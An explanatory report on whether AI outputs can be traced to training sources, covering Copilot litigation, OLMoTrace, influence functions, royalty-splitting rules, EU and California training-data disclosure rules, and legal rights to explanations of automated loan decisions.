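The page that contains an output's wording, the pages that most influenced the output and the page that proves it may all be different. Suppose a chatbot writes "Keller works in Graz" about a tax adviser. A newspaper page in the training data might contain exactly those words about a footballer called Keller. The pages that did most to make the model answer "Graz" might be about other Austrian tax advisers. Her firm's staff list would prove the statement, but it may not have been in the training data.

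People also want sources for different reasons. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) defines data attribution broadly, as establishing whether a model used a particular work to produce an output, and warns that people who want it may have conflicting aims. A fact-checker needs a document that supports the model's claim. Academics may let a chatbot use their papers for free if it cites them. Songwriters want royalties when their work influences a generated song. Programmers who publish code on condition that users credit them care whether the output's text matches theirs, and some have gone to court over it.

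### Credit for copied code

GitHub, a website owned by Microsoft, hosts code that programmers share. Much of it is open source, which means others may reuse it under certain conditions. One of the most common is that every copy must include the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice. GitHub and OpenAI developed Copilot, a tool that writes code, by training a model on billions of lines of public code. Several programmers sued because Copilot sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word but left out their names and licences.

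The programmers relied on section 1202(b) of the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids people to intentionally remove or alter "copyright management information", such as an author's name. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), a federal appeals court rejected this claim on 16 September 2026. The court accepted that the programmers could sue because they faced a substantial risk of injury. But it held that the law covers only the removal of information from a copy of an existing work, whereas Copilot and a related tool "create new works that never contained that information". The court also found that the programmers had forfeited a second theory, which concerned the model's input rather than its output. Two claims for breach of contract remain in the complaint.

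In *Doe v. Github* (2026), CCIA, a technology industry association that supported the defendants, acknowledges that generated code can still infringe copyright after the ruling. It adds that close similarity between two works can be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the author's information.

The court's distinction is easy to apply to conventional software. A program removes the author's name if it copies a file and deletes the first ten lines, which contain the name. A model that generates the same code one token at a time also leaves the author uncredited, but it has no file to delete the name from. The distinction is harder to maintain if the weights contain a copy of the code, as the Munich court found they did for song lyrics. The American court took no evidence on what the weights contain. Because it was ruling on a motion to dismiss, it relied on the complaint's description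 of Copilot as a system that completes code from statistical patterns.

Had the programmers won, Copilot would have needed a way to detect that it had just reproduced someone's code.

### Searching for the same words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a check is possible even for a very large dataset. The system works with the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data as well as their weights. It compares each answer with all 3.2 billion training documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds on average.

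Reading all those documents for every answer would take too long, so the researchers built an index in advance. It lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that starts there. The sentence "Maria Keller works in Graz" produces five entries, which start with "Maria", "Keller", "works", "in" and "Graz". As in a dictionary, all entries that start with "Keller works in" are next to each other, and software can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it still has to search. For 4.6 trillion entries, this takes about 42 steps.

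OLMoTrace then works as follows:

1. From each position in the answer, find the longest passage that also appears word for word in the training data. Ignore passages that lie inside longer ones.
2. Keep the passages that are longest and use the rarest words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the system keeps 23.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each passage.
4. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that favours documents sharing distinctive words with the question and answer.

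In one example, an OLMo model wrote a Tolkien-style story, and OLMoTrace matched the words "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The line is best known from the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so it probably did not originate in the fan fiction, and the model may have learned it from many other pages. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of an answer or citations for it.

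Exact matching also fails when a model changes a few words. Suppose the training data contains the line "total = price * quantity" and a model writes "sum = price * quantity". Only "= price * quantity" still matches, and that text may also appear in thousands of unrelated programs. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. A tool that credited authors through exact matches would therefore miss many programmers whose code a model had only slightly altered.

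A search for matching text may be enough for Keller. Article 15 concerns where the company obtained her data, which is a question about the training dataset rather than the cause of a particular answer. It covers only "available" information, but a page that software can find in seconds is arguably available. The search would still find only the names and identifiers that someone thinks to enter, a problem OpenAI described to the Irish authority.

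### Estimating which pages changed the model

The most direct way to measure a page's influence is to train the model again without it and compare the answers. A developer with 365 million pages would have to do this 365 million times. Influence functions are a way of estimating the results from a single trained model. Koh and Liang adapted them from statistics to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula, which in words is:

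influence of a page on an answer = (slopes for the answer) × (inverse of the curvature) × (slopes for the page)

Training uses these same slopes to adjust the weights. If the page and the answer have similar slopes, training on the page also made the answer more likely. The curvature measures how quickly the slopes change as the weights move. Where the curvature is high for a weight, removing one page would barely shift that weight, so the formula divides by the curvature.

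A two-weight model shows how much the curvature can matter. Suppose the slopes are (0.3, −0.1) for the page and (0.2, 0.4) for the answer, and the curvature is 2 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second.

- Ignoring the curvature: 0.3 × 0.2 + (−0.1) × 0.4 = 0.02
- Using the curvature: (0.3 ÷ 2) × 0.2 + (−0.1 ÷ 0.5) × 0.4 = −0.05

A positive score means that removing the page would increase the error on the answer, so the page helped to produce it. This page seems to have helped if the calculation leaves out the curvature, but seems to have made the answer less likely if the calculation includes it.

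In a real model, the curvature is a table with one entry for every pair of weights. For 8 billion weights, that is 64 billion billion entries, far too many to compute or store. All methods for large models therefore simplify the table, and some leave it out. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse and colleagues, 2023) was the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million weights. It examined the models before the further training that turns them into chatbots, so its results could help explain how an answer became possible, but not why the finished chatbot gave that answer rather than another.

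The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change in the weights would reduce the error. Developers rarely train language models for that long, and Sindlinger and colleagues note that the usual corrections alter what the formula measures. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the measured effects of removing or reweighting training examples.

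### Influential pages often don't state the fact

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to a model with 8 billion weights and its entire training dataset of 365 million passages. Its method, TrackStar, compresses the slopes for each passage into about 65,000 numbers. The index takes up 87 terabytes, more than a hundred times the size of the text at four bytes per token.

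The researchers used about 5,400 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. For each fact, they retrieved ten passages with TrackStar and ten with BM25, which only compares words and ignores the model. They checked whether any of the passages stated the fact. To measure influence, they trained the model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed.

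| Method | Facts for which a top-ten passage stated the fact | Average change in the probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83 percentage points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11 percentage points |

Ordinary text search was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had a larger effect on the model. However, this test measures what a passage adds to a finished model, which may differ from what that passage contributed during the original training.

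The individual results show why the two can diverge. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top-ranked passage was about another Alemayehu, a professor in California. The researchers suggest that in such cases a model may guess from statistical links between names and nationalities. When the question was where the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from, the top passage was a listing for an Amsterdam orchestra. Some results were noise, such as a podcast advertisement for the question of where Cadillac was founded. Keller might therefore ask for the source of "Graz" and receive a page about another Maria. That could be an accurate account of the model, but it wouldn't help her find and correct a false statement about herself.

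Chang and colleagues found that influential passages stated the fact more often as models grew and trained on more text. The gap between the passages that influence an output and the passages that state the fact may therefore be smaller in today's much larger models.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a stricter test in which they knew what each model could have learned. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts that the text supported, such as the capital of a country. It answered about 660 correctly. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of any of those 660 facts, such as Paris and France, along with many that mentioned only one part, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model failed on only 261 of the facts that the first had gotten right. It probably got many of the others right from related facts or common associations, though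 the filter may also have missed some sentences. For answers produced from related facts or associations, the developer may not be able to name any document that states the fact, because the model can produce the answer without having been trained on one.

The researchers used the 261 lost facts to test three influence methods. At best, 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact. With K-FAC, the most consistent method, 66% mentioned only one part. About a fifth were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Results were better for some grammatical patterns, where up to 86% of the top sentences contained the right pattern. The models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

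The sources identified also depend on the attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models. The methods variously relied on gradients, the model's internal activations, separate text-comparison models or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately on how to rank the training documents, but those that used different kinds agreed little. Two experts using different methods could therefore name different sources for the same output from the same model.

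Attribution methods are still improving. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train copies of a model to be more or less likely to give an answer, then measure which training texts the copies get better or worse at predicting. This did better than earlier methods on measures of influence, but they still call attribution "a fundamental open problem".

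### A thousand documents and one answer

Even a perfect measurement of each document's influence would not settle who deserves credit. Suppose a model's training data includes 1,000 documents that state a fact, and the model needs at least 50 of them to learn it. If the developer removes any one document and retrains, the model gives the same answer. By this test, each document has zero influence, although the model would not give that answer if all 1,000 were removed.

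Influence functions can give low scores to documents about common facts for another reason. Chang and colleagues suggest that models learn such facts early, so the slopes for those documents are small by the end of training.

Now suppose the developer has to pay €10 for the answer. The result depends on the rule for dividing the money:

| Rule | Payment |
|---|---|
| Pay for the effect of removing each document alone | Nothing to anyone |
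| Divide equally | 1 cent per document |
| Pay the documents that the model needed before it knew the fact | 20 cents for each of the first 50 |
| Pay whoever published the fact first | €10 to one publisher |

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, supports the equal split. It measures how much each document adds when it joins the dataset, averaged over every possible order. In this example, a document makes a difference only when it is the 50th to arrive, which happens in one of every 1,000 orders, so each document receives a thousandth.

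The result can also depend on who owns the documents. Suppose two publishers each own 500 of them, and the developer pays each publisher for the effect of removing its catalogue. Removing either catalogue leaves 500 documents, so neither publisher gets anything. If they merge, removing their combined catalogue leaves none, and the merged company gets the full €10. If one publisher owns 960 documents and the other 40, the larger one gets the full €10.

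A real model doesn't learn a fact at a precise threshold, but the problem remains whenever many documents can substitute for one another. More accurate software could show the effect of removing a document or a catalogue, but not which rule is fair, so the parties to a licence or the legislature would have to choose one.

### Royalties for each output

Some companies and music societies have begun to pay, or are preparing to pay, based on attribution. In September 2025 STIM, a Swedish society that represents more than 100,000 songwriters and other rights holders, announced a licensing agreement with Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that generates music with AI. STIM called it the world's first licensing agreement with such a company. Desmarais (2025) reported that Songfox would use software from another company, Sureel, to trace generated music back to human works.

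*STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, published by CISAC, an international confederation of collecting societies, presents tracing outputs to their sources as a nearly solved problem. It states that each output "can be traced back to the human-created works that influenced it" and that revenues become "auditable in real time", but it gives no error rate. STIM is more cautious on its website, where it calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method".

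STIM's payment rules reflect this caution. AI companies pay separately for training and for the music they generate. STIM divides the training money equally among all works in the licence and intends to divide the money for generated music according to each work's measured influence. Where the measurements are unreliable, it will instead use information about how the company used the works in training. At first, companies must submit attribution reports every month so that STIM can evaluate the technology. The scheme is partly an experiment, and it started with two start-ups and a limited number of works.

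Musical AI offers a similar attribution service and has worked with SOCAN, the Canadian music rights society. In publishing, ProRata launched a search service called Gist and promised to share half its revenue with publishers according to how much their articles contributed to its answers. ProRata has an easier task than Sureel because Gist looks up articles when a user asks a question, so it can record which ones it used instead of having to find their influence in the model's weights.

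The independent evidence comes mainly from tests of published research methods, and does not show how accurate these companies' own software is. In the most relevant study, *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on music by different creators. They measured each creator's true contribution by training a model leaving out that creator's whole catalogue, then compared the result with attribution methods' estimates. One experiment used recordings from 22 catalogues, and another used melodies and harmonies from 100.

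Two methods could rank the creators similarly but give them scores that differed by orders of magnitude. In the experiment with recordings, a higher score tended to go with a lower true contribution for 6 of the 22 creators under one method and 3 under another.

A ranking of training sources is not enough to divide royalties. If Anna's work contributed more than Ben's, the fair split could be 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. Some faster attribution methods produce only a ranking, and *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes this as a limitation of its own method.

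Zhang and colleagues also worked out when a creator should receive royalties rather than a fixed fee. Their royalty rate is how much the true contribution rises, on average, when the measured score rises by one, divided by a number for how much the creator dislikes uncertain income. If the true contribution rises by 0.2 and the creator's number is 1, the royalty rate is 20%, and a fixed fee makes up the rest of the payment. With perfect measurement, the same creator's rate would be 100%. In the experiment with recordings, current methods were so inaccurate that nearly all the creators would have done better with a fixed fee.

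This rule assumes that someone wants payments to depend on contributions. In the same analysis, a company interested only in its own profit would choose a fixed fee even if it could measure contributions perfectly, because it would have to pay creators extra to accept the risk of royalties. A rights society or regulator that wants royalties would therefore have to insist on them.

Attribution scores are also weak evidence in a copyright dispute. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) warns that they "do not establish copying or entitlement to compensation" without other evidence. A song can influence a model because the model learned an ordinary chord progression from it, which is not the kind of copying that GEMA alleged in Munich.

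An AI company may also be able to lower the scores. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) showed in a small experiment on books that ordinary further training can reduce authors' payments while the model continues to imitate their style. In the most extreme case, the authors' share fell by more than half under one attribution method and by about a sixth under another, though the model also became noticeably worse at predicting the authors' text. A company could do this without falsifying anything or knowing which attribution method was in use. Hiring a neutral outside firm, as STIM requires, would not prevent this, because the experiment already assumed that such a firm ran the attribution with access to the real model and books.

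## Can a developer list what a model was trained on?

Listing training data doesn't require estimating how each document influenced the model, because the list describes searchable files, not weights. But a large dataset contains billions of documents, and few come with a record of who owns the rights. The same novel may appear on a pirate site, in a third-party dataset and in long excerpts on a fan page. Some of the text is output from other models, whose own training data may be unknown. Companies also regard their choice of data as a trade secret.

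### The EU's form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires only a summary of the training content, though it applies to open-source models too. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that providers must complete. It covers every stage of training, but generally not the documents that a chatbot looks up while answering. What a provider must disclose depends on where the data came from:

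| Origin of the data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Datasets that anyone can download for free | Name and link for each "large" dataset, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages it collected itself | Names of its crawlers (programs that collect pages), dates, types of site and the most important domains |
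| Its users' data | Which of its services the data came from |
| Synthetic data, which AI models generate | Names of the models if they are on the market, otherwise information about them |

A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind, such as text or images, that the provider used. For web pages it collected itself, the provider must list the top 10% of domains, such as example.com, ranked by how much content they supplied. Small and medium-sized firms need only list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large company and a start-up each collected pages from 2 million domains, the company would have to list 200,000 and the start-up 1,000.

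Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a provider used her work. If a newspaper published one of her stories online, the list may include the newspaper's domain, but it won't show whether the provider used her story. Her own small website will probably fall outside the top 10%.

Her novel may also be in Books3, the collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. At 125,000 tokens per book, Books3 is about 25 billion tokens. A provider that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets larger than 300 billion tokens, so it could leave out Books3 even if the collection counts as a public dataset. In *EU transparency obligations for AI providers have come into force*, Rettighedsalliancen, a Danish group that represents rights holders, criticises the rule for covering only large datasets.

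The rule on domains has another large gap. The form treats Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers get pages from, as a public dataset, so a provider can name it without listing any of the domains in it. For unlisted domains, the Commission only recommends that providers voluntarily answer rights holders' questions.

Providers also don't have to reveal the mix of sources, and they give the total size only as one of three broad ranges. The highest range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, so Llama 3's 15 trillion would fall into the same range as a dataset ten times as large. The European think tank Open Future had proposed precise figures, according to its paper *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*.

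The Commission's AI Office can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It checks whether the provider completed the form correctly, but does not investigate whether the provider used a particular work.

### What developers have published

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for completed forms in January 2026. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. They scored all five on up to 242 points for transparency, meaning that the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and for usefulness, meaning that people could access and understand the document.

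Apertus, a family of Swiss language models, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document on Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. When asked whether it had trained the model on public data, Microsoft answered that it follows the law on personal information.

These scores mostly measure how well a developer completed the form. Bria AI trained its image generator only on licensed data and scored 95% for usefulness. But the form requires so little detail about licensed data that a photographer could not use Bria's answers to check whether it had one of her pictures.

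Many large developers published their first summaries around the start of enforcement on 2 August 2026. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), for example, carries the date 30 July. By early December the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 80 summaries. It listed another 46 models that it believed should have one. AIAL had graded 64 of the summaries, including these:

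| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Small developers and public projects received the best grades, so a lack of staff is unlikely to explain the large companies' weaker ones.

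In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI names only one public dataset, Common Crawl. Where the form asks for domain names, OpenAI gives types of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". It dates its web collection from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, and doesn't explain who collected the early pages.

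OpenAI also says it used synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and from specialised models that it doesn't name. A novel in GPT-5.4's training data could therefore influence GPT-6 Astra through text that GPT-5.4 wrote, even if a perfect list of Astra's training files didn't include the novel.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but didn't say which of its dated versions they had used, so an outsider couldn't look up the pages. Google covered whole families of models in a single document, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones. Mistral did not name its crawlers, and website owners need those names to block them.

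The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 providers. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that the Office aimed its copyright questions particularly at companies that had not published summaries or had stayed out of voluntary talks.

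### A list of every work

Members of the European Parliament want providers to disclose far more. Their non-binding resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), calls in its preamble for "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content". It rejects the argument that the mere identity of other people's works can be a company's trade secret. The main text asks the Commission to propose that companies document their sources for a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office. Parliament adopted the resolution in March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions.

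In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission did not commit to such a list. It pointed to the existing form, and said it might revise the form and would explore other ways to help rights holders get information.

Copyright applies without registration, so an itemised list of copyrighted works would have to include almost every blog post, photograph and forum comment in the dataset. But at 100 bytes per web address, a list of the 3.2 billion documents behind the OLMo models would take up only 320 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

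But such a list might not help the novelist. If the provider took her book from a pirate site, the list would contain the site's address, which she may not know. Adding authors and owners would be much harder, because many pages don't identify them.

### California's summary law and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, also does not require a list of works. Developers of generative AI systems must publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that addresses twelve topics, as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

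xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general in December 2025. It argued that its datasets and the way it uses them are valuable because they are secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the company relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect free speech, property and due process.

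In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but did not decide whether the law is constitutional (Jones Walker, *When Courts Become the Regulator*). xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in July, when outside groups filed their arguments, and CAIDP expected a ruling later in the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

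xAI's argument has some merit against a detailed public list, which could show competitors which sources the company considers worth collecting. It is weaker against a summary. xAI has published one for Grok 4.5 under the EU's rules, and AIAL gave it a C for both transparency and usefulness. A company can evidently describe its training data without revealing much about how it selected or combined the sources.

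### Asking about one's own works

Under the June 2026 version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), a copyright owner could send a developer the registration numbers of her works. The developer would have 30 days to search its datasets and tell her which of the works it had used. Each further day of delay would count as a separate violation. She could claim at least $1,000 per violation, after giving the developer notice and another 30 days to comply.

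The developer would have to find altered copies as well as exact ones, for instance with "approximate content fingerprints". For text, one common method divides each document into overlapping runs of words and counts the runs that two documents share. A 100,000-word novel contains 99,998 runs of three words. If a pirated copy changes 500 words, at most 1,500 runs differ, so about 98.5% still match. The method can recognise copies of copies, but it would miss a translation or a summary that another model wrote.

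Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who introduced the bill, argued that copyright owners have a right to know whether developers use their works, according to CalMatters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that developers would have to check huge amounts of online material against a copyright system not designed for this. For example, one image may be registered, another free to reuse and a third in the public domain.

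That objection is strong against a duty to identify every protected work in advance, but much weaker against the June version of AB 412, under which the owner starts the process by identifying herself and her registered works. The developer can then search for one novel without knowing who owns the other documents. Alajaji (2026), writing for EFF, also argued that federal copyright law may prevent California from regulating this, and that owners can already get information by suing. But an owner who doesn't know whether a company used her work takes a considerable risk by suing to find out.

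But the bill required developers to search the datasets and records they maintain without requiring them to keep those datasets, so a company that deleted its training data would have had little to search. A state senate committee shelved the bill on 13 August 2026.

### How feasible is a complete search?

The Allen Institute for AI has published OLMo's training data, which shows that a developer can keep and share a complete dataset. OLMoTrace can search all of it in seconds. A dataset ten times as large would need a larger index, but each lookup would take only three or four more steps. The size of a text dataset alone is therefore a poor reason for refusing to search it for a novel.

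Some developers may not be able to publish their training data as OLMo's did. Licences may forbid it, and publishing copyrighted books would make them available to everyone. A company could instead keep its data private and let rights holders submit passages to a search tool. The tool would reveal far less to competitors than a public list, though they could still use it to check for particular sources. OLMo also provides no register of who owns each document, so it doesn't solve the problem EFF raised.

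Rights holders would still have to trust the company's answer unless an auditor could confirm that the company had searched the complete dataset, whereas anyone can repeat a search of OLMo's training data.

### From the list to an output

If the novelist finds her book in the dataset, she has evidence that the developer copied it while collecting the data. She may have a claim for that copying alone, since, as the Munich court remarked, a summary does not replace a licence. But finding the book there doesn't show that it shaped a particular answer. Llama 3.1 was trained on *Sandman Slim* but can reproduce almost none of it. To link her book to an output, she would need evidence from the output or from an attribution method.

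## Can a model's decision about a person be explained?

When a bank refuses Maria Keller a loan, the reasons are more useful to her than a list of the model's training data. Her income may be too low or her debts too high, or the bank may have recorded either figure incorrectly. With the older lending software from the first section, an employee could look up the reason in the log. A neural network combines all the details of an application in calculations that use the same weights for every applicant, and it produces no log of reasons.

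### From a detailed account to a few reasons

France has the strictest standard, though it binds only public authorities. In 2018 a group of senators challenged a law that lets authorities decide individual cases solely by algorithm. They argued that some algorithms revise their own rules, so officials can't know which rules led to a decision. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld the law on several conditions in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018). The authority must understand the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. The authority therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that can change its own rules without the authority's control and approval. On appeal, officials must reconsider the case without relying on the algorithm alone.

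Most neural networks don't revise themselves in this sense, because their weights stay fixed after training. An authority that tests and approves each new version could probably avoid the ban on self-revision. But it would still have to provide the detailed explanation, which is much harder to give for a network than for a tax formula.

In the leading EU case, a mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". Even if the calculation is complex, the agency must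 describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted her to receive the mathematical formula and her value for each factor. The EU court decided that neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the agency might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The agency must show anything it considers a trade secret to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

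The explanation must be both accurate and short. Older lending software can meet both requirements with a sentence such as "We refused you because your debts exceed €10,000," which leaves nothing out. A complete account of a neural network's decision would list billions of calculations, and any short account would omit most of them.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers more decisions than the GDPR right but requires less. The GDPR right applies to fully automated decisions, while Article 86 also applies when an employee decides on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, recruitment and the assessment of claims for public benefits. Under Article 86, the bank must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

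It is unclear whether banks have this duty yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for these systems to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Article 86 was not postponed, so it falls under the general date of 2 August 2026 in the amended text (reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. It could also point to the exemption for systems that were on the market before that date and whose design hasn't changed significantly since.

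American credit law requires the least detail. A lender that refuses an application must give specific principal reasons, and stating that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) interpretation of this rule, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. The CFPB considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help.

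The CFPB had also published two circulars on AI. Circular 2022-03 covered lenders that use complex algorithms. Circular 2023-03, as reproduced by the banking advisory service Compliance Alliance, told lenders not to pick reasons from a standard checklist if the real ones weren't on it. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It did not dispute their content in the withdrawal notice, according to *Federal Agency Interpretation* by the NCLC, a consumer law centre. The duty to give reasons for refusal comes from the statute and its regulation, which remain in force. The CFPB amended that regulation with effect from July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns those reasons. Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*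 (2026) reports a new Circular 2026-03 that restates the duty for AI, but this may be a mix-up with the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, whose number and content are very similar.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | What the person can demand | Applies since |
|---|---|---|---|
| French constitutional ruling | Public authorities' decisions made solely by algorithm | A detailed, intelligible account of how the algorithm handled the case | June 2018 |
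| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Fully automated decisions with serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on most listed high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026 on paper, perhaps December 2027 in practice |
| US credit law | Refusals of credit | The specific principal reasons | 1970s |

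### The dispute over the GDPR

Before the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, lawyers had argued for almost a decade about whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. Goodman and Flaxman predicted in 2016 that the regulation would in effect create one, and that this would be a serious challenge for machine learning. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They pointed out that only the preamble, which isn't binding, mentions an explanation of a particular decision. On their reading, Article 15 entitles people to general information about how a system works, but not to the reasons for their own result.

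Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the binding text requires "meaningful" information. They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest an automated decision.

The EU court reasoned in much the same way. It found that a person can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, and it based the right on Article 15, using the preamble as support. Two of the right's critics, Wachter and Mittelstadt, went on to suggest in 2017, with Chris Russell, that companies could tell people what would have led to a different result, without revealing how the model works inside. The court gave a very similar example of a sufficient explanation.

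### Feature attribution and counterfactuals

Feature attribution gives each detail of an application, or feature, a score for how much it contributed to the result. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It applies the Shapley value, the rule from game theory that supported an equal split among 1,000 documents in the section on sources. For Keller's loan, it works as follows:

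1. Choose a reference, such as a typical approved applicant or the average of many applicants.
2. Replace the reference's details with Keller's one at a time, and record how much the model's output changes at each replacement.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of replacement and average the changes for each detail.

The resulting scores add up to the difference between Keller's result and the reference's. With 20 details there are more than a million combinations, so the software usually tests a sample.

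A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the application, usually the smallest one, that would have led to a different decision. Software can find this change by altering Keller's details and rerunning the model until it approves her.

Neither method requires anyone to interpret the weights. That matters to a bank that rents a model over the internet, since it can submit altered applications but can't inspect the weights.

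### One refusal and three accounts

Suppose the bank's model approves a loan only if the applicant earns at least €30,000 and owes at most €10,000. Keller earns €24,000 and owes €15,000, so she fails both conditions. The reference for SHAP is an approved applicant who earns €40,000 and owes €5,000. The model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

| Income | Debts | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: €40,000 | Reference: €5,000 | 1 |
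| Keller: €24,000 | Reference: €5,000 | 0 |
| Reference: €40,000 | Keller: €15,000 | 0 |
| Keller: €24,000 | Keller: €15,000 | 0 |

If SHAP replaces the income first, the output falls from 1 to 0, and replacing the debts then changes nothing. If it replaces the debts first, they account for the whole fall. SHAP averages over both orders and assigns −0.5 each to income and debts, so they appear equally responsible.

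In her real application, Keller earns €24,000 and owes €15,000. The model would still refuse her if she earned €40,000 with the same debt, or if she repaid €10,000 on the same income, so neither factor makes a difference when tested this way.

The counterfactual is that she must earn €6,000 more *and* owe €5,000 less.

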